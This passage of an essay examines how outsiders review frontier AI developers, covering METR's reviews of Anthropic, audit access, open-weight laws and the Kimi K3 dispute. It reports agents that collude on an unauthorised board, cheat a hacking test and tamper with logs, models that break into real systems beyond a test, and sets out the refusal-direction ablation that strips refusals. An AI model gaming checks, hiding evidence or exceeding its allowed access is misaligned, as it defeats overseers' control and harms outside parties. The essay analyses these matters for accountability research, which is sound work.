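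Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of a catastrophe was low. But they believed this mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe even if it is misaligned, but this reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

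The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This finding illustrates the knowledge-imbalance objection, which applies even if no one acted in bad faith. An account of how monitoring went wrong can help people evade it, so a careful editor has a reason to cut it. That account is also the least flattering part of the report. If the sensitive passages tend to be about failures, the public version will look better than the full one even when the editor is thinking only about security.

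METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed part of the company's February report. The report argued that catastrophic risk from a model automating research was very low. It relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and its questions too crude to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

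So a reader who knows only that METR "agreed" with Anthropic has missed most of what METR found.

### A speed-up of almost exactly two

METR's next assessment went deeper but left the public with less to check. It covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models help build their successors could advance too quickly for overseers to keep up.

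*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers from 12 August to 29 October. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. In its public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

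The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a number well below 2, and nobody could have found out how close it was by testing Claude. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR made its own estimate by comparing Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team thought the company was now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but that figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how hard the tasks were. The team therefore relied on other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most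 of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic explained the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. There is a decent safety argument for not helping every laboratory go faster, and an obvious commercial one. Both would justify the same cuts, so an outsider can't tell which one motivated them.

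METR could at least publish its conclusions, including unwelcome ones, and say where a redaction mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Six days at OpenAI

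OpenAI set different terms when it let in three outside researchers after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research, who was a METR contractor. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Apart from redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing they considered important to their conclusions.

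A good deal about OpenAI became public as a result. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises how about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. The agents found a way to cheat on every task in a hacking test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs.

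But OpenAI also defined the period of the incident, 7 to 13 July, and the investigators mostly kept to it. Choosing the dates is a less visible way to control a review than deleting sentences from it. A reviewer can report accurately on one week without ever learning what happened the week before.

### What each kind of access can test

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain why the type of access limits what a reviewer can conclude. (This is an earlier paper than the one on open-weight safeguards by Casper and others.)

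| Access | What the reviewer can do | What the reviewer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only ("black-box") | Measure how the model behaves on chosen tasks | Abilities the tasks didn't bring out, and the causes of a fault |
| Internal workings ("white-box") | Fine-tune the model, search efficiently for prompts that defeat its refusals, trace behaviour inside it | How the training produced the behaviour, and what happens in real use |
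| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Compare the developer's claims with its training records, test results and incident logs | Anything the developer didn't record or doesn't hand over |

Black-box testing is better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, mostly knowing little more about the model than a customer would. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more and harder tasks. Even a failed task is ambiguous, since the model may have lacked the ability, misread the instructions or held back.

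A good black-box tester can still find something alarming. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published this in August. A tester who ran the test only once would have had about a four-in-five chance of seeing nothing wrong.

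A reviewer who has a model's weights can actively search for problems. For example, fine-tuning a model to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, reveals capabilities that its refusals hide. Few companies give outsiders this much access. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more limited access, which covered internal models and their raw reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used this access to examine whether AI agents inside those companies might escape control.

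Reviewers can use documents to answer different questions, such as whether the developer's tests would have caught the fault. For a review in March, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from its public report on Claude Opus 4.6, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what the public would not see.

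Sometimes the request for documents does the work by itself. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed, across 481 million transcripts, which turned up nothing else as serious. METR hadn't yet found anything. Anthropic simply had to get its records in order for a stranger. (It used Claude to examine the 9.2 million transcripts its first scan had flagged, so a sceptic might like someone to repeat that step with another company's model.)

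None of the three kinds of access can replace the others. Casper, Ezell and colleagues want serious audits to include all three, and suggest auditors could work on the developer's premises or through a special interface, so that the developer needn't hand over the weights.

### What companies tell everyone

Most people will never get any of this and have to rely on what developers publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score those disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives one point for each "yes" on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover how a company built its model (including the data and computing power), what it discloses about the finished model, and how people use the model after release.

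*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on transparency. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects.

Some of the fall comes from changes to the index, which had new indicators and several new companies. But scores also fell for companies in both editions, such as Meta, which went from 60 to 31.

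The scores did not consistently favor either companies that publish their models' weights or those that don't. IBM publishes weights and came first by a wide margin. But DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26), which also publish weights, all scored below Anthropic (46), Google (41) and OpenAI (35), which keep their strongest models closed. A company can release a model and still tell people very little about it, as the two senators complained of Meta in 2023.

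The index counts whether a developer disclosed something, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, or even that the company has been candid. The index is poorly suited to detecting a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2", which is true and public but unhelpful.

### Testers without an invitation

Anyone with a paid account can in principle test a closed model, but testing requires doing things that the terms of service often forbid, such as trying to get harmful answers. Reid Southen, a film artist, lost access to Midjourney after he demonstrated that it could produce close copies of film stills.

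Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that the risk of being sued or losing their accounts puts people off doing useful research. Some developers run access programmes for researchers, but the developer chooses who gets in. They ask companies to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. They also ask companies to promise not to close those people's accounts for such testing, with someone outside the company helping to decide who counts as a genuine researcher.

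A criminal could claim to be doing research, so the proposal bases protection on a tester's conduct rather than job title. A tester who harms other people or ignores the reporting rules gets no protection. Many software companies already treat people who look for security flaws in roughly this way.

Software also has established ways to report a flaw, which AI models mostly lack. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer it concerns. The shared centre suits AI particularly well because the same flaw can affect several developers' models. A string of characters that gets past one model's refusals may also work on its rivals, and a tester who tells only one company would then leave the others exposed.

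These reforms would be inexpensive and wouldn't require developers to reveal any weights. They would make black-box testing safer for testers but wouldn't let them see anything new.

### What researchers learned from open weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can study it without an invitation from its developer. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined how 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights refuse requests.

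As a model processes a request, it represents the text at each step as a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi and colleagues recorded these lists for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. If it is what makes the model refuse, then deleting it should stop the refusals. So they scaled r to length one, measured how far each activation x pointed along it, and took that part away:

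x′ = x − (x · r) r

With that direction removed, the models answered most of the harmful requests and otherwise behaved much as before. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. The researchers also found that a string of characters already known to defeat refusals can work by suppressing this same direction, which helps explain its effect.

Researchers could not have gained this understanding by chatting with a closed model. It suggests that trained refusals are so easy to remove because they depend on very little. Nobody could have published this explanation without also publishing a method for removing refusals, and people now use versions of that method to produce "uncensored" copies of open models.

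Developers can study their own closed models in the same way, and Anthropic employs many people who do. But then the company decides what to look for and which results to publish.

### What the weights leave out

A second study shows the limits of what outsiders can learn from a model's weights. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of certain books various models could reproduce. (Gokaslan is the former student who copied GPT-2.) The usual method is to prompt a model many times and count the matches. With the weights, the researchers could instead calculate the chance of an exact match by multiplying together the probabilities the model gives to each successive token. To have an even chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row, a model must give each correct token a probability of about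 98.6 per cent on average, since 0.986 multiplied by itself 50 times is about a half. Imitating a book's style would not produce probabilities that high.

The version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights met this standard for about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. But the models had memorised little of most books in the study.

The model may have memorised that book because the training data contained many copies of it, or because the data contained thousands of fan sites and reviews quoting the famous passages. The weights are consistent with either explanation, and Meta hasn't published the data that would settle it. The difference could matter a lot to a court, or to someone trying to stop a model from memorising medical records.

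In *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) accept that openness lets people examine, reuse and build on a model. But they argue that companies call very different things "open", sometimes little more than a downloadable file. Companies also often withhold the training data, which outsiders need to properly explain how a model behaves. Even a fully documented model can behave unexpectedly once it is in use.

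They also argue that full openness wouldn't spread power very far. Building a large model, or running one for millions of users, takes computing power, data and labour that a handful of companies control. Those companies also maintain some of the main programming tools, and they benefit when outsiders improve models that fit their products. This is a good argument against the idea that being able to download a model makes everyone equal. It is a less convincing reason to be indifferent to downloads, because Arditi and colleagues were able to do their work with somebody else's weights and without a data centre.

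### Power as well as knowledge

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, thinks the critics of openness have the danger backwards. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to proposals that governments license the strongest models and restrict who may have them. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose these models do become as powerful as the people calling for restrictions fear.
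2. Somebody will still have full access to them, mainly the companies that build them and the governments that oversee those companies.
3. Full access to a model is worth much more than an account with a service, because the owner can retrain it and use it without anyone's limits.
4. So restriction hands an enormous advantage to a few organisations, and takes from everyone else the means to notice how they use it or to defend against it.

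Howard adds that such a prize would attract the people who shouldn't have it, and that models can be stolen, which would defeat the restriction's purpose. He would rather regulate what people do with models. The title refers to the Enlightenment, when societies came to trust ordinary people with knowledge and the vote, despite objections from those who already had both.

In 2023 this was mostly speculation, but METR's November assessment provides some evidence for it. By then Anthropic's staff had models that the public couldn't use, those models were probably speeding up the work on the next ones, and most of the best evidence about this was confidential. This gives the company an advantage over the public in power as well as knowledge. METR reduces only the advantage in knowledge, because it can tell people that the company is accelerating but can't give them the model or slow the company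 down.

But Howard's conclusion also depends on people being able to use a powerful model to defend themselves about as well as others can use it to attack them. That may be true for finding bugs in one's own code, but it looks much less likely for biological weapons, where a million well-meaning people with the same model don't offset the harm that one malicious person could do. And if Widder and colleagues are right about computing power, publishing the weights would leave the largest companies well ahead anyway. Howard has identified a real drawback of restriction, which grows as models become more powerful, but he hasn't shown that release always does less harm.

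### The case for a few reviewers

Defenders of closed models have a better answer than they had in 2019 to the question of what outsiders can know. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic concedes that it should be publicly accountable but says it can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives a few evaluators deep access and has them report their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access much like a staff member's, and can publish without a veto.

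Six people with this access may learn more than thousands without it. Suppose a thousand outsiders test a model and each has a one per cent chance of noticing a certain fault. If their chances are independent, somebody will almost certainly find it. But if the fault is in the company's monitoring, or in how it counted a survey, all thousand have no chance of finding it by testing the model. None of METR's main findings about Anthropic this year could have come from downloading Claude. On the other hand, six people busy with risk reports probably wouldn't have discovered how refusal works in 13 different models.

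Review by a few outsiders can work, but only if they are the right people for the job and are free to say what they find.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those companies' employees work at the same research centre as METR. SE Gyges thinks METR might have to step aside under the rules that bind accountants, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will.

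METR's record partly answers the objection that companies can revoke a reviewer's access. A captive reviewer wouldn't have told the public that the company's evidence was inadequate, that its monitoring was weaker than it looked, and that it had plausibly already passed its warning threshold. But the objection still stands, however honest METR is, because outsiders can't see what criticisms a reviewer left out to keep its access, and it is easier to be blunt when the risk is low.

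Reviewers' publication rights have improved quickly. Anthropic could have suppressed the entire October review, but two weeks later METR was publishing under terms that let it say when a redaction mattered. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, and the November assessment shows how much those redactions can remove. A reasonable fix would be to have someone other than the company decide whether a redaction is justified. Alternatively, a second reviewer with no ties to the first could read the same unredacted evidence and say whether it supports the same conclusion.

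Cotra, one of the three who went to OpenAI, thinks even that would be too little. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that auditors normally check claims against a standard, and no standard exists for loss of control over AI. Companies report alignment test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Researchers can't develop good methods if all they get is somebody's confidential judgement of the evidence. An expert's verdict is most useful in a mature field, where other experts know roughly how it was reached, and this field is very young.

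So far, the companies have chosen their own reviewers. A developer that expects a bad report can invite a gentler reviewer or none at all, and the public will see only the reviews that took place. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but hadn't done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company also created the trust, so the trust is not fully independent of it. A government could appoint reviewers itself and require companies to give them access, even if a company disliked the reviewer. This would go further than the disclosure that some laws already require.

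## Rules that target risk and how they treat open models

Supporters of the separability argument think governments can regulate a model's dangers directly and treat openness as one factor among several. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have written rules that try to do this. If the argument is right, these rules should work about as well for a model that anyone can download as for one offered only through a paid service.

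### The European exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly equivalent to foundation models. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the models, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Businesses can then read most of what the developer would otherwise have had to send them. The copyright policy and data summary are still compulsory because published weights reveal little about the training data.

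The exemption applies only if the licence is truly free. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or require very large companies to ask permission. Llama 2's licence would have failed because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models have all four basic duties, and Article 55 also requires them to test their models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

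The duties that open-source developers are exempt from require them to supply information, which publishing a model partly does anyway. The extra duties are meant to prevent harm, which publishing the weights doesn't do. So it is reasonable for an open licence to excuse a developer from writing a manual, but not from testing whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

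Some of these duties suit open models better than others. A developer can test a model before release whether or not it plans to publish the weights, but it can't monitor what people do with downloaded copies. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges this problem. The Code encourages open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

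### Disclosure by scale in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make no exception for open models. California's definition of deploying a model includes letting other people copy or modify it, so posting weights online triggers the same disclosures as launching a paid service.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the main duties begin | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same as California, after amendment |
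| What the developer must do | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report serious incidents | Much the same as California |
| Time allowed to report an incident | Depends on the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Allowance for open models | Lighter duties below systemic risk | None | None |
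| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The American laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the companies it covers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. It could avoid that fine by writing a lax framework, but the public would be able to see that it was lax. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

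SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. This would help somewhat with a risk report like Anthropic's, but the company still decides what to remove.

All three laws use the amount of computing used in training as a rough measure of danger. Regulators can estimate it before a model exists, and it doesn't depend on whether the developer plans to publish the weights. But it can miss dangerous models, because a developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and get similar abilities with much less computing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the best American models despite their shortage of chips. A distilled model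 could therefore fall below the threshold and still be as capable as a model above it. The Commission can designate such a model anyway, but California's threshold has no such exception. Because of the revenue requirement, a smaller company with a very capable model would also have to publish only a basic report and report serious incidents, without needing a safety framework.

### China's unsettled balance

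The best open-weight models come from China, so Chinese policy matters more to their release than any of these laws. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called on the world to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doesn't take this as a promise that the releases will continue, as some observers did, because Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese regulations likewise give "equal emphasis" to development and security. Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

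China has good reasons to allow open releases for now. These releases put Chinese technology into products around the world, win customers for Chinese cloud services, and attract investors and staff to young companies that don't have enough chips to serve many users themselves.

The Chinese government lets people download models and run them privately, despite its concern about control. Getting online in China involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance, developers train some political discipline into the weights, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. So Webster doubts that the government would stop releases out of fear of dissidents using open models. He thinks the models' growing cyberattack skills are a more likely reason.

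China's rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* found that, as of July 2025, they dealt mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with unexpected abilities. Tse and colleagues describe how a national standards committee has also urged developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and warn users of the risks. These measures give the state much more influence over AI services inside China than over copies of the weights in other countries.

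But the government could still stop a Chinese company from posting weights. Webster infers that officials didn't see an unacceptable risk in Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4, since they allowed all three.

### The American dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights on 27 July, according to an interview by Michael Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations. K3 was cheap, and it came close enough to the best American models to alarm people in Washington.

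On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several milder measures in 2025. One was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Another was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues worried about stifling innovation had blocked all these measures, but some of those colleagues had since left.

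The administration also accused Moonshot of theft. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials said the company had used distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model, and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Officials accepted distillation as a normal way to make small, efficient models, but objected to doing it covertly and on an industrial scale. In CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries.

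These complaints were about where K3 came from and how Moonshot made it. If Moonshot did copy Fable, the copying would have been just as wrong if it had kept K3's weights secret, though publishing them spread the benefit to everyone else.

### Who signed the letter, and what they stood to gain

On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, became the letter's public face when he shared it in his first post on X, but Microsoft had organised it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

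OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's first signatories, but OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Microsoft's August copy lists about 270, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

The signatories admitted that nobody can control weights after release and that altered copies are hard to trace. They still argued against a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They also cited open-source software as proof that transparency can be safer than obscurity. Heartbleed and xz make that evidence weaker than they implied, and the letter doesn't address the fact that many AI harms have no patch. Their point about undetected failures is better supported, given what METR found in Anthropic's unpublished records.

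Most of the participants had money at stake. As Shepard (2026) points out, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so wider use of open models raises its sales. Many of the other signatories build products on models they didn't have to train. The companies missing from the first list were the leading closed developers. Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these developers would gain most from a crackdown.

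David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open models. The source didn't name the companies, so the claim doesn't contradict Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

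Researchers' interest in the Chinese models was less commercial. Few American open models were as good, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, worried that losing the Chinese ones would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

### Amodei's case for testing instead

Amodei answered on 27 July that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not affect the people he was worried about, because criminals "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He conceded that it would protect American AI companies from competition. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

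Amodei thought the tests should also determine whether open weights add to the danger, instead of either side assuming the answer. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. His position is almost the same as the separability argument, though he also thinks open models may pose a higher risk.

He disagreed with the letter mainly about whether wide access favours defenders. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while making and distributing vaccines would take years. A test can show whether a model has that ability, but not how fast a country can vaccinate its population, so regulators would also need evidence about defences.

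Anthropic also had an obvious interest in this position. A large company that already runs such tests can afford them more easily, and action against distillation would protect Anthropic's own product. But the tests would have applied to Claude too, and Amodei had rejected the measure that would have done most to remove cheap rivals from the American market.

The testing of Kimi K3 gave a small preview of how this might work. The British and American testing bodies published their joint assessment on 23 July, after Moonshot had released the model but four days before it posted the weights. They found that K3 was significantly worse at cyberattacks than the best models. The assessment was quick and useful, but if the testers had found a serious danger, neither government could have ordered Moonshot to withhold the weights. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective.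 He thought China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons, because they would threaten China too.

### What Washington did afterwards

In early August the White House settled on a framework that lets American developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. It didn't plan to publish the framework. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text states that nothing in it should restrict open models once developers have released them. This is the opposite of the usual worry that safety rules will burden open developers most. Venkatasubramanian, who wanted researchers to keep their access to Chinese models, thought the framework might unintentionally help Chinese open-source companies.

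*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Members of Congress had proposed narrower limits. A House bill would stop federal agencies from buying software built on models from certain foreign developers. A section of the Senate's defence bill would make the Pentagon stop using models from ten named Chinese companies. It would also cover models substantially derived from them, so that nobody could avoid the rule by fine-tuning and renaming a model such as Kimi.

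The government acted more forcefully on computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the gap between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

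This rule fits the separability argument better than a ban on open weights would have, since it treats open and closed models alike. It also affects foreign developers before the weights exist, when it can still make a difference. But it is a blunt way to deal with risk, because the chip shortage slows harmless Chinese models as well as dangerous ones.

### Two schemes for release by evidence

None of these governments has a rule that connects test results to a decision about the weights. Two proposals are meant to make that connection.

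*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access, with more openness for models that developers can show are safe. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was still useful to science, only credentialed researchers could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already do something similar, checking applicants' identities and holding them to security standards. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

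Government safety institutes would work out the thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The proposal gives no numbers, because in July 2025 there was no agreed way to measure what an open model added to a particular threat. Models in the middle tier could leak, as LLaMA did, since it was also meant for approved researchers.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, goes further into how a developer should reach its decision. It asks the developer to consider four things together:

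- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do in the worst case, after someone skilled has fine-tuned it for harm.
- **Threat source:** who could use it, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's own.
- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can prevent the harm or recover from it.

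The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much danger a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what the society can absorb, so the same model could be safe to release in one year and not in another.

The developer then assigns the model to a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can publish a green model with ordinary documentation. A yellow model needs a slower or narrower release, for example through a hosted service or to vetted researchers first. The developer must suspend the release of a red model.

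### One imagined model

Suppose a company has trained Heron, a model with 100 billion weights, on 40 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in training at six times the weights times the tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

That is more than twice the EU's threshold but less than a quarter of California's. In the EU, Heron's developer would have to meet the full set of duties even if it released the model under an open licence. In California, it would have none of the duties for frontier models, even if Heron proved very good at hacking.

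Tse and colleagues would have the developer look at what Heron can do. They give no numerical thresholds, so the thresholds here are invented, as are Heron's scores on a set of hacking tasks.

| | Heron as a paid service | Heron as a download |
|---|---|---|
| Version the developer tests | The finished model with its safeguards | A copy fine-tuned for hacking |
| Tasks solved | 8% | 24% |
| Yellow zone begins at | 30% | 20% |
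| Red zone begins at | 60% | 40% |
| Zone | Green | Yellow |

The downloadable version falls in the yellow zone because the developer has to test an altered copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and use a stricter threshold to make up for the lack of monitoring and account bans. The developer also can't assume that only experts matter, since one expert can post an altered copy for everyone else.

Suppose a separate test finds that even a fine-tuned Heron helps no more with biological weapons than a search engine does. Heron would be green for biology but yellow for hacking, and a cautious developer would go by the worse result. It would give Heron to software companies for three months so that they could find and repair flaws, and let other customers use it only through a monitored service.

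After three months Heron still solves 24 per cent of the tasks. But many companies have fixed their software, and a rival has published a model that solves 26 per cent. The developer decides that society can now absorb more risk, moves the start of the yellow zone from 20 to 25 per cent, and publishes Heron as a green model.

Each step is reasonable, yet the model didn't get safer. The developer changed the threshold and had a commercial reason to do so. Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each factor. This lets a developer take account of real defences, but it also makes a release easy to rationalise. They recommend outside audits for models that surpass the best closed ones, and periodic reviews of how much risk a series of releases has added. Heron would get neither the audit nor an independent decision about the threshold. Giving that decision to a safety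 institute, as *Beyond the Binary* suggests, would help.

(The framework, which Z.AI's staff helped to write, presents the company's short staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example.)

A year later, somebody invents a better way to fine-tune models, and altered copies of Heron start solving 45 per cent of the tasks, which puts Heron in the red zone. A company that had kept it as a paid service could switch it off the same day. But Heron was released openly, and suspending the release now would not help, so the framework can only recommend that hosts, defenders and other developers respond.

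### Where separability fails

Nobody can recall published weights, so a rule based on evidence has to work before the evidence is complete. NTIA's plan to monitor first had the same problem. Regulators can require the same testing from developers of open and closed models, but a mistaken test does much more harm if the weights are public.

The effect of incident-reporting duties also depends more on openness than it appears to. Suppose two companies covered by SB 53 each have a model that criminals use in ten serious attacks. The closed developer might find six of them in its logs, while the open developer might learn of only one, from a newspaper. Even if both obeyed the law, the state would get six reports about the closed model and one about the open model, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the open model was safer.

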